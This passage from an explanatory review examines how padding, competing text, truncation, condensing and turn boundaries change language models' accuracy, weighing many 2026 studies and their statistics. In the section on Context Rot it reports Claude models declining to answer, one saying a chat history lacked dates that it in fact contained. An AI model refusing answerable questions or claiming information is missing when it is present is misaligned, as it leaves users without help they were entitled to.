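The likely reason is how models track token order. Each token has a position number, and in models like Llama the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart their numbers are. In the example above, the evidence has positions 1 to 100, and the question starts at position 30,101. During training, whenever two tokens were 30,000 positions apart, the positions between them were filled with readable tokens. With masking, the model gets only 120 readable tokens, separated by a gap of 30,000 positions, a pattern that never occurred in training. Masking therefore tests whether a model can handle an empty gap, and a model that fails this test might still read 30,000 ordinary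 tokens without trouble.

### The same filler, visible and hidden

The obvious check is to leave the same filler visible. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) does this with a simple retrieval task. The input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. The neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text is more sentences in the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.

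Besides accuracy, Liu measured the probability that the model gives to the correct code:

loss = ln(probability with no filler / probability with filler)

A loss of 0 means the filler did not change the probability, and a loss of 0.69 means the filler halved it. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They are median losses at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler.

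| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Loss | Probability of the right code divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler, visible | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| The same filler, masked | 0.48 to 0.54 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing sentences | 0.11 to 0.21 | 4.76 | 117 |

(The first two accuracy ranges cover the three fillers at 32,000 tokens. The third covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000.)

The visible filler puts the evidence as far from the question as the masked filler does, and it gives the model 32,000 more tokens to sort through. If length or distance caused the drop in score under masking, the model would score no higher with visible filler than with masked filler. It scores more than 40 points higher, so for this model and task the drop comes from the gap. Masking is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of length.

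The result varies among small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost much less to masking, between 0.1 and 0.4. OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 to visible neutral filler at only 2,048 tokens, with an accuracy of 0.91, so added length hurt at least one model. Liu tested five models in the retrieval task, none with more than 3 billion parameters, and ran neutral filler beyond 4,000 tokens on few of them.

Retrieving a code is also easier than solving a problem. Liu therefore repeated the masking test on MMLU and found much the same harm as Du and colleagues, with losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B. At 4,096 tokens Liu compared three kinds of padding, without competing text, on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

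| Padding on MMLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral filler, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral filler, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

Whitespace lowered the score by 23 points, while the same amount of ordinary filler lowered it by less than 2. Whitespace was by far the most harmful of the three for this model, although Du and colleagues chose it because it seemed the least distracting text. Thousands of spaces in a row may be as unfamiliar to a model as a gap in the numbering. But the whitespace did no harm at 2,048 tokens, so its amount matters. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

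Du and colleagues' first experiment supports that possibility. Liu's paper lists whitespace as Du and colleagues' only visible neutral padding, but they also used essays, which were visible and unrelated to the MMLU questions. Llama's 24.2% loss with essays was therefore not caused by gaps or runs of spaces. It could still come from the distance between evidence and question, since the essays stood between them.

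### Competition for attention

Both the harmlessness of neutral filler in retrieval and the harm from competing text follow from the way a model divides its attention. The weights add up to 1, so whatever one token gains, others lose. The rule for dividing them is called softmax:

attention on the evidence = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ)

Here s is the score of the evidence, meaning how well it matches what the model is looking for at that point, and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens. Suppose the evidence is one token with a score of 10, among a thousand filler tokens with a score of 0:

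22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000 × 1) = 0.957

Now add three rivals with a score of 9.5:

22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000 × 1 + 3 × 13,360) = 0.349

It would take about 40,000 more filler tokens to do as much damage as those three rivals. Filler alone can still do harm, however. With 32,000 filler tokens and no rivals, the evidence keeps only 0.408, though it would keep 0.990 if its score were 15 instead of 10. So the harm from neutral text depends on how far the evidence outscores it, and length and competition both increase the same sum.

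Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured these scores in the Llama 3.1 8B attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) that do most of the retrieval. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same subject that lacked the answer. On average, a token from one of these on-topic passages drew about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler. If such passages make up a tenth of the padding, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to padding.

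This predicts that the first few competitors do most of the harm, and the accuracy results match. Gao and colleagues kept the input length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and replaced increasing amounts of the filler with on-topic passages. In one of the full-length tests, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss came with the first 10% of the replacement. A model with 80 billion parameters showed the same steep initial drop.

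A related argument concerns the strongest competitor instead of the sum. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the competitors' scores as random draws from a bell curve. The more draws there are, the more likely it is that one of them comes close to the evidence. They derive an upper limit on accuracy:

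accuracy ≤ g + (1 − g) × Φ(t)^N

N is the number of serious competitors, g is the accuracy the model would have without using the evidence, and Φ(t) is the chance that a single competitor stays below a danger level t standard deviations above the average. With g = 0 and t = 3, the limit is 87% for 100 competitors and 26% for 1,000. To hold accuracy steady, the evidence's lead has to grow roughly with √(2 ln N), from about 3.0 standard deviations at 100 competitors to 4.3 at 10,000. These figures are only illustrations, because real scores are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped. N includes only the text that could pass for the evidence, which may be a small part of a long input or most of it.

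Liu's measurements link attention to errors more directly. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change attention directly.

However, most of the loss behind the low scores with competing sentences would remain even if the model read the input perfectly. Liu drew the nouns at random, so about one sentence in 51 gives the river another code. An input of 32,000 tokens has about 50 such conflicts, and nothing in the task as described shows which code is right. A perfect reader could do no better than give all 51 codes equal probability, for a loss of ln 51, or 3.9, compared with the 4.76 that Liu measured. At 8,000 tokens there are about 13 conflicts, so the loss would be ln 14, or 2.6, compared with a measured 2.82.

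The competing sentences had little effect on accuracy unless they gave a second code for the river. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a conflict, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00, although the other sentences had the same form as the evidence. With at least one conflict, it was 0.25 to 0.52. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so Liu's data cannot show how similar but consistent sentences affect accuracy at greater lengths. In a conversation, it is often clear which of two values to use, for example because the user has corrected the first, which makes the task easier than Liu's.

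Passages that lack the answer give a fairer test of competition. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which held the answer. In one version, the other 19 were those that a search engine ranked highest for the question. In the second version, 15 of the 19 came from far down the ranking. The number of passages was the same and the length nearly so, at about 1,500 tokens. The share of exactly correct answers was:

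| Model | Answer passage only | 19 close competitors | 4 close, 15 distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The swap recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of Qwen's 29.5, though Qwen's gain could be chance. The four close competitors still present, rather than length, could account for much of the rest of the loss if the first few competitors do most of the harm, as in Gao and colleagues' results. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, the swap did not improve Qwen's score on this measure.

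Another experiment by Gao and colleagues gives better evidence that the amount of text itself matters. They kept about 26,000 tokens of on-topic passages in the input and varied the amount of random Wikipedia text around them, from about 105,000 tokens down to almost none. Accuracy rose as the random text shrank, on both models they tested. The number of close competitors never changed, so the random text itself must have lowered accuracy. They also shortened inputs while keeping the *proportion* of on-topic passages fixed, and describe the result as the pure effect of length. This test isolates length less well, because cutting the whole input by four fifths also removes four fifths of the competitors.

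### Larger models and harder problems

Most of the models discussed so far are small and answer without much reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models that write out their reasoning first, adding either a random document or a misleading text written for the particular question. The table shows three of the paper's 11 tests: MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several documents), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 2025 AIME (a mathematics competition). Each cell gives the scores with no added text, a random document and a misleading text, in that order.

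| Model | MuSiQue | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 | 84.4 / 72.0 / 69.8 | 87.7 / 81.3 / 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 | 81.6 / 76.5 / 76.3 | 76.0 / 69.8 / 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 | 78.2 / 75.3 / 73.2 | 93.0 / 86.7 / 90.0 |

When the answer had to come from the input, the misleading text hurt Gemini far more than a random document did. On the self-contained science and mathematics questions, the two did about equal harm. This fits the idea that competing information matters most for retrieval, while almost any extra text can disrupt reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score is a clear exception.

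Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80%, which overstates the typical loss. They average scores across the 11 tests with a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores much more weight. The 80% drop was in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same results gives a drop of 45%.

Reasoning does not seem to protect a model from a distraction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added one irrelevant passage to graduate economics questions. Models that reason by default scored higher overall than models that cannot reason, but lost as much accuracy when the passage was added. A single passage adds little length, so this is evidence about the effect of content rather than length.

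The cleanest test of length on strong models comes from Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*. They placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, in front of a mathematics problem. The whole problem comes after the padding, so no evidence is far from the question, and nothing in the plays could pass for part of the problem. The text is visible and reads normally. On 400 olympiad problems the results were:

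| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the plays | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

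All five models lost accuracy, by 2.5 to 9.8 points, although the smallest of these losses could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the losses ranged from nothing for Gemini to 20.7 points for gpt-oss-120b. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs barely changed the scores of the two models tested, so an unfamiliar subject is probably not the reason. Most of these losses are small compared with the 26 points that models lost in Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations, which usually stayed below 8,000 tokens. The models and tasks differ, but length alone is unlikely to explain much of that 26-point drop.

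The models also reasoned less, mainly because they checked less. They reached a first answer after nearly as many tokens as without padding, then stopped sooner. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took almost finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding in the input, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding and the same reasoning so far.

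Less checking explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning that models had produced after the plays, telling them to check everything again. Gemma then reached 68.3% with the plays still in the input and 71.8% with them removed, close to its normal 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.5% and 69.3%, well short of its normal 74.5%. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text in front. After training, it reasoned almost as long with 32,000 tokens of padding as without, but the padding still lowered its accuracy on an easier set of problems from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before training.

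## Removing text without removing the evidence

Instead of padding a short input, an experimenter can cut part of a long one and ask the same question again. This is closer to what chat services do when they drop or summarize old messages, and it needs no invented filler. If the score rises after the cut, the removed text was probably lowering it.

Cutting text from a conversation may also remove information the answer depends on. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the third turn and asks for a dessert recipe in the twentieth. An experimenter who deletes turns 2 to 15 may well get a recipe with almonds in it. The answer is worse because the input no longer mentions the allergy, not because the input is shorter.

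*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls this signal loss. The signal is a minimal part of the input that is sufficient for the correct answer, and everything else is distractor, whether it is neutral filler or competing text. An input can contain more than one such signal. For example, if the user mentions the allergy twice, either mention is enough.

### Two ways to cut the same input

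Arjmandi cut the same test problems to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length under two protocols. Middle removal, which many earlier studies used, ignores what the text contains. With a full length of L and a share α to keep:

kept text = first αL/2 + last αL/2

At α = 0.25, truncation keeps the first 4,000 and last 4,000 tokens of a 32,000-token input. Distractor-aware truncation first locates the signal, then cuts only from the remaining text.

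Each test needs a different method for locating the signal. BABILong scatters short factual sentences, such as "Mary went to the kitchen", through the text of old books and asks where a person or an object is. These sentences use only four names, six places, three objects and a fixed set of verbs, so a simple text pattern can find them. Arjmandi keeps all of them and thins out the book text between them. This removes only neutral filler and keeps more than the minimal signal, because the competing sentences about other characters also stay.

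GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between nodes and asks which nodes a search reaches from a starting node in a given number of steps. For example, with the links A→B, B→C, D→E and E→C, a two-step search from A reaches C. The search never visits D or E, so removing the links that start there (D→E and E→C) doesn't change the answer. Arjmandi recomputed the answers to all 550 problems of this type from the shortened lists, and every one matched the original.

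The BABILong results, on 240 problems for each model, look like this at 25% of the original length:

| Model | Score on full input (average of two runs) | Change after middle removal | Change after distractor-aware truncation | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.138 | +0.083 | 0.221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | −0.175 | +0.104 | 0.279 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | −0.433 | +0.008 | 0.441 |
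| GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | −0.613 | +0.017 | 0.630 |

Middle removal left all the factual sentences in place in only 0.8% of the problems, so its results alone could be mistaken for evidence that all four models need long inputs and that the strongest model needs them most. GPT-5.5 lost the most because it had been answering nearly everything correctly. The last column roughly estimates the damage from lost evidence, assuming that the two effects add up.

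The 0.8% slightly overstates the problem, because a question may need only one of the sentences. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.31 after middle removal, above the 0.17 expected from picking one of the six places at random.

Sixty of the 240 BABILong problems contain no book text, so distractor-aware truncation has nothing to cut from them, even in the "25%" condition. If scores on these 60 stayed the same, the gains on the other 180 were about 0.11 for Haiku and 0.14 for Sonnet. Middle removal can only delete facts from the 60 problems. Opus's score fell from 1.00 to 0.40 on those that need one fact and from 0.90 to 0.10 on those that need two.

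Arjmandi explains the flat results for Opus and GPT-5.5 by saying both were already at their ceiling. That explanation fits GPT-5.5, but Opus scored 0.72, which left plenty of room to improve. On the 20 two-fact problems at 32,000 tokens, Opus scored 0.40 before the cut and 0.35 after it, a difference of one answer. The book text doesn't seem to have made those problems hard for Opus, unless the quarter of it that remained was enough to do so.

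On GraphWalks, removing the middle of the input lowered every model's score by between 0.35 and 0.43, while distractor-aware truncation didn't change any of them significantly. Haiku's gain of 0.083 under truncation could easily be chance, since its two runs on identical full inputs differed by 0.044.

### When the evidence is there and the score still falls

MRCR v2 is the test in this set that looks most like a chat. The user makes the same request several times over a long conversation, and the model must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the third of several poems on one subject. Arjmandi dropped other turns but kept the first message, all the repeated requests with their replies, and the final question, so the cuts did not change which reply was correct.

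Sonnet still lost 0.112, a statistically significant drop, though small next to the 0.655 it lost after middle removal. Arjmandi suggests that the deleted turns held some useful context that the definition of signal missed. Alternatively, the cut may have made the near-identical requests and replies harder to tell apart by leaving less text between them. Either way, a model may use more than the logically sufficient evidence. Opus changed by −0.060 and Haiku by +0.198, but with 50 conversations neither change was significant.

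Oolong, the negative control, asks which label is the most or least common in a long list. Every item is evidence, so there is no distractor to remove. Arjmandi instead recalculated the correct answer from the remaining items. The three Claude models' scores then changed by between −0.055 and +0.027 under the two protocols, and none of the changes was significant. Changes this small don't support the paper's conclusion that removing items hurts accuracy however one does it. A better reading is that the two protocols give similar results when both have to remove evidence, and that these models found a list a quarter as long no easier to count.

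### Full chats and evidence-only chats

*Context Rot* reports the best-known version of this experiment with conversations. Hong and colleagues asked models 306 questions about past chats, each once with the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with a focused input of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the focused input, including models that reason before answering.

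The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. This reply is as unhelpful to a user as a wrong date, but it is a different failure, and making the model less cautious might fix it.

Hong and colleagues worked for Chroma, which sells retrieval software. This software finds the relevant passages so that the model doesn't have to read everything, which gives the company a commercial interest in the result. They also adjusted the focused inputs by hand, so some of the gain may come from tidier evidence.

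The questions come from an academic test with no such product behind it. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) hid the chats containing the evidence among unrelated ones, about 50 in all. The short version kept the evidence chats whole, so tidying cannot explain the difference in scores. GPT-4o scored 0.870 on the short version and 0.606 on the full history, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.744 and 0.334. These are old models, but they too scored higher on the shorter text.

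In a newer comparison, *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 22.2% of the *LongMemEval* questions from the full history and 78.0% from ten retrieved messages. However, they limited the "full" history to its latest 100,000 tokens, so here the long input, rather than the short one, may have lost evidence. The limit removes only about an eighth of a typical history, which is probably too little to explain the 56-point gap.

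In *LongMemEval*, other models wrote the assistant's side of the chats, so the tested model's own replies can't have caused the drop in performance. But removing the text that isn't evidence reduces tokens, turns and unrelated subjects together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The shorter input is also not always better. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) found that accuracy with the full history fell from 82% to about 65% as the history grew to 300 conversations, yet the full history still beat the memory systems tested. In *BioMem* (2026), the full history beat four memory methods on 325 medical questions, partly because retrieval misses evidence. But even when a simple retrieval method had found all the required evidence, only 70% of answers were fully correct, against 94% with the full history. As with Sonnet on MRCR v2, the surrounding text may have helped.

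### Condensing a history

Cutting whole turns from a chat is risky because nobody knows in advance which ones a later request will need. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested keeping only the last four turns of sharded tool-call tasks, where the first message states the goal. GPT-4.1's score fell from 62% to 52%, while Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at 81%.

Their own method condenses the history instead. After every four turns, Llama 3.3 70B rewrites those turns as one user message and one reply, which replace the originals. A simple rule skips this step when the text looks too dense to shorten safely. They tested the method on ten sets of conversations, six of them Laban and Hayashi's sharded tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B also answered the requests, the history shrank significantly (p = 0.009), by up to 72% on the math problems. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.118), and the paper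 concludes that condensing saves tokens without compromising performance.

The p-value does not support that conclusion. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if condensing had no effect, so a high value may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. The test compared ten averages, but three were unchanged, which left only seven. For a two-sided test to reach the usual 5% level, at most one of the seven could go against the rest, and its change had to be one of the two smallest. The published 0.118 also matches a one-sided test of whether condensing *raises* scores. A two-sided test, which also covers harm, gives about 0.24.

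The seven averages also use different scales. The test ranks changes by size, so a drop of 0.71 on a ten-point rating ranks below a rise of 1.35 percentage points in math. On a common scale of 0 to 100, that drop would be the largest of the seven changes.

A confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data, is much more useful here than a significance test. Distractor-aware truncation made no significant difference to Opus on either BABILong or MRCR v2. On BABILong the 95% interval runs from −0.033 to +0.050, which rules out a large effect. On MRCR v2 it runs from −0.213 to +0.091, so a serious loss is still possible. Anyone arguing that shortening is harmless has to say beforehand how much loss would be acceptable, then show that the interval excludes anything worse. In *BudgetBench*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) found almost no difference between shortened and full inputs in one small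 test, but left the question open because no interval established that the two were equivalent.

The average for *MT-OSC* probably combines real gains and real losses. Singh and colleagues also ran 13 models on conversations of at least six turns. Average accuracy on the sharded tool calls rose from 67% to 74%. On a task that asks ten questions about a document, the average rating fell from 8.67 to 8.01, and all 13 models got worse. Condensing helps with sharded tasks because it gathers the pieces into one message. It probably also causes signal loss by removing details from the document that later questions need.

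Condensing also changes the wording. In one published example, the user asks how far Elvis is from his house and mentions that he drove west for five hours. The model guesses a speed of 60 miles an hour and gets 300 miles. The condensed user message keeps only what the user wrote, as intended, but the condensed reply gives the 300 miles as fact and omits that the speed was a guess. For the 12 tested models other than Llama 3.3 70B, the replies are also no longer the model's own. A change in score could therefore come from fewer tokens, fewer turns, having the facts gathered together or different replies.

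Zhou and colleagues measured how much evidence is lost when chats are condensed. They tested six systems that turn chats into summaries, notes or lists of facts. To rule out poor retrieval, they gave the answering model exactly the entries that came from the relevant messages. With four of the six systems, the model still did substantially worse than it did with the original messages. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that one such system lost more of the evidence when the same chats were joined into longer sessions.

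An experimenter can avoid this loss by having a program write the summary. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, used 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar records, in which each turn changes some numbers and asks a question about them. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with an exact statement of the current numbers, average accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. However, the statement also leaves the model much less to calculate. For example, a model told that warehouse B holds 40 crates no longer has to add up the deliveries. Şenol therefore describes the comparison as a test of a remedy, not of a mechanism, because replacing the history shortens the input, removes the earlier replies and supplies the correct numbers at the same time.

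## Dividing a fixed amount of text into more turns

Shortening a conversation history usually removes both turns and tokens, so it can't show whether turns themselves do harm. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only how many turns it is split into. This is difficult in a live conversation because every extra turn also produces an extra reply.

### What a turn boundary adds

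Suppose a user sends a contract as ten messages of one paragraph each, the model answers "Noted." every time, and the user then asks about a deadline. An experimenter could copy the transcript, including the ten replies, into a single user message with the same question at the end. This flattened transcript keeps the same words in the same order and removes only the turn boundaries, so the boundaries must be responsible for any change in the score.

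Unlike a line break, a turn boundary adds role markers from the chat template. These add only a few tokens, but the model has learned to interpret them during training. The speaker also changes at a boundary, so "Noted." is the model's own text in the original but text quoted by the user in the flattened copy. In a live chat, each boundary also gives the model a new chance to answer, so it may commit to a wrong answer or end the task too soon.

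Flattening can't test the effect of that new chance, because the replies already exist when the experimenter copies them. To test it, the experimenter has to let the model reply, and then the two versions no longer contain the same words. Li and colleagues run the reverse experiment. They keep the turn boundaries and change the content by replaying fixed user messages and editing the earlier replies.

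### The same transcript in one message

Few published experiments compare a conversation with a flattened copy of it, and their results point in different directions.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, using tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. One version presented the history as separate messages in the model's own chat format. The other put the entire history, including the model's reasoning and the tools' output, in a single user message. Three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6 to 8% higher with separate messages. Rerunning the test with a different random seed changed scores by up to about 3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

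However, the transcripts did not stay identical, because the models made their tool calls live and one different early call can change everything after it. The flattened version also had its own heading and speaker labels, so some of the loss may come from an unfamiliar layout. Still, there is no sign here that separate turns are harmful. In a further test, keeping earlier reasoning in the history raised the two Qwen3 models' scores by about 3 to 5%, although this lengthened the input and added more of the models' own text.

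*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) found a more mixed result with 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. Each question is the last turn of a two-to-five-turn conversation in which the model has generated its own answers to the earlier, related questions. A second model checks the final answer against a list of facts it should contain. The factual score combines the share of those facts that the answer covers with the share of the answer's statements that the reference answer supports.

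When the researchers put the history into one message, the factual score was higher than with separate turns or with the final question alone. The answers also used fewer tokens per correct fact, but they contradicted the reference more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that the multi-turn format makes a model more cautious and wordy. If so, flattening the history into one message changes how readily the model makes definite claims, and whether that helps depends on how harmful a wrong statement would be. The result also suggests that the text of the history did not cause the lower factual score in separate turns, since the same kind of text did not lower the score in a single message.

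The loss with separate turns was small. The factual score fell on 12 of the 13 models, with an average drop of 7.5% across all 13, compared with 39% in Laban and Hayashi's sharded conversations. Chen and colleagues' final question is complete, so the model never has to revise an answer because a missing fact arrived late. The tasks and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference is consistent with late disclosure causing most of the loss in sharded conversations.

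Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of turn count from that of length. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the same final questions with different amounts of preceding history, a longer history made the answers wordier but lowered the factual score only slightly. Their comparison by number of turns is weaker evidence because conversations with different numbers of turns, such as two and five, end in different questions.

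A simpler version of the flattening test uses solved examples. Developers often show a model a few questions with their answers before the real question, either within one message or as earlier turns of a chat. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared the two on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, with the same two examples each time. Averaged over four wordings of the prompt, the accuracies were:

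| Model | No examples | Two examples in the prompt | Same examples as earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.4% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86.5% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

For three of the four models, the examples hurt performance when they were in the prompt and improved it when they were separate turns, though one of the three improved only slightly. The turn markers probably show the model where the examples end and the real question begins. Without them, a small model may mix up the questions, much as the models in Zhang and colleagues' padding test often answered a neighboring math problem. The size of the effect depends on the wording. Llama 3.2 3B scored 36.6% with one of the four wordings and between 75% and 78% with the others.

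The format may have little effect on stronger models. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for testing models in Chinese, also compared examples in one string with examples as a dialogue, and found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT were not sensitive to the format. In all of these example tests, the earlier "replies" are correct answers supplied by someone else, which makes them a much easier history to work from than a real chat, where the model's own earlier replies may be wrong.

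How a model handles turn boundaries probably depends on its training. *TurnWise* (2026) started with a model that scored 13.9 points lower on a multi-turn test than on a single-turn one. Adding conversations with up to two user messages to its training data cut the gap to 2.0 points, while adding only the first turn of the same conversations left a gap of 8.6. Longer conversations helped less than the two-turn ones, with gaps of 4.0 points for up to four turns and 4.9 for up to eight. Under a different training method, which teaches the model from pairs of better and worse answers, adding multi-turn data did not reduce the gap, which started at 5.4 points.

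### Equal token budgets

Flattening removes the turn boundaries from a finished transcript. Another approach lets models converse live but limits the total number of tokens they can write. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used this approach with two-player games in which each player has information the other cannot see.

Each player gets a budget of 128 tokens, or 256 for the pair, and the researchers divide it over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. They count every message as a turn, so 16 turns are eight exchanges. The limit for each message is

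tokens per message = 256 / number of messages

which gives 128, 64, 32 and 16 tokens. A model's private reasoning does not count toward the budget. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of each game with GPT-4o, Gemma3-12B, Qwen-VL8B and two Gemini 2.5 models, Pro and Flash, which they tested both with and without thinking. The games and results were:

| Game | Task | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|
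| MD3 | Pick the photo that the other player describes out of six | Worse for every model |
| Tangram | Pick the described geometric shape out of four | Worse for every model |
| COVR | Answer a question about two photos, with each player seeing one | Mostly flat |
| Chess | Decide which of two positions came earlier in the same game | Somewhat better for Gemini without thinking, near chance for the other non-thinking models |
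| Name game | Find the one person who is in both players' lists | Better |

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that more turns should never hurt. Suppose Alice and Bob can send one message each. Alice describes a photo in 128 tokens, and Bob picks a photo. With 16 messages between them, Alice could send the same description in eight pieces of 16 tokens, and Bob could tell her to go on after each piece until the last, then pick. So the players can do at least as well with 16 messages as with two, and they might do better by asking each other questions.

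This argument works for any comparison with the two-message game, but not quite for a comparison between four messages and eight. The players have to alternate, so when one needs two messages for what used to fit in one, the other wastes a message in between. As a result, four full messages of 64 tokens do not always fit into eight messages of 32. This makes little difference to the photo game, where the models used far less than their budget. The argument is also about what the best players could do, so a lower score with more turns may reflect a bad strategy rather than trouble reading a conversation with many turn boundaries.

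On COVR, the effect of extra turns on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed with and without thinking. Accuracy fell from 61.5% at two messages to 58.8% at 16 with thinking, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% without it. With 1,000 examples at each length, each difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if the samples at different lengths were independent. The 2.7-point drop could therefore easily be chance, while the 6.1-point rise probably is not. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and dialogue may provide some of the same benefits, which would explain why the non-thinking version gained more from extra turns.

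The gains in the name game are less impressive than they look, because the models usually proposed one person per message and so got more guesses when there were more messages. A player who names a different person from a list of nine each time has a 1 in 9 chance of having named the right one after one message and a 7 in 9 chance after seven. A simple program that proposes random people in this way did better at 16 messages than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

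The drop in the two picture games has a similar problem. Players could stop as soon as they had an answer, and many stopped early. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of the 16 allowed messages on average, which at 16 tokens each is less than 64 of the 256 tokens available. The total amount of text fell as the number of allowed turns rose, even though the guesser was told in its prompt that asking for clarification was better than guessing wrong. Because the design equalizes only the token budget, Bob may have picked the wrong photo when 16 messages were allowed because he had read less about it.

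This failure still depends on the number of turns, because each turn boundary gave the model another chance to finish too soon. But it is mostly irrelevant to a user's twentieth request in a chat, where the user decides when the conversation ends.

Short messages could be another cause of the drop, because the prompt for a 16-message game limits each message to 11 words. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash with a fixed limit per message, so that more turns meant more text in total. MD3, Tangram and COVR still did not improve consistently, which suggests that short messages are not the whole explanation. In an earlier, spoken version of the photo game, people averaged 10.6 words per message and 5.5 messages per photo, and picked correctly 86 to 91% of the time, even with 12 wrong photos to rule out.

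Eisenstein and colleagues also checked whether the models agreed with each other too readily. In chess games with eight messages, one player sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it. When the other player accepted, the answer was right 90% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% for Pro, both above the models' overall accuracy. Too much agreement is therefore unlikely to explain why extra turns didn't improve results.

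The study cannot measure the effect of role markers. Its prompts list the earlier messages as numbered lines labeled "ME" and "YOU", so even a game with 16 messages reaches the model as one block of text, which is already flat in the terms of the flattening test.

### From one piece to eight

Laban and Hayashi varied the number of turns more directly. They took 31 instructions, each split into eight pieces, and had GPT-4o merge the pieces into seven, six and so on down to two, with only minor rewording. The one-piece version was CONCAT, which lists all the pieces in a single message. They ran each of the 248 resulting versions ten times with GPT-4o and ten times with GPT-4o-mini. Across the versions of an instruction, the task and the information stay the same, and the amount of user text changes little.

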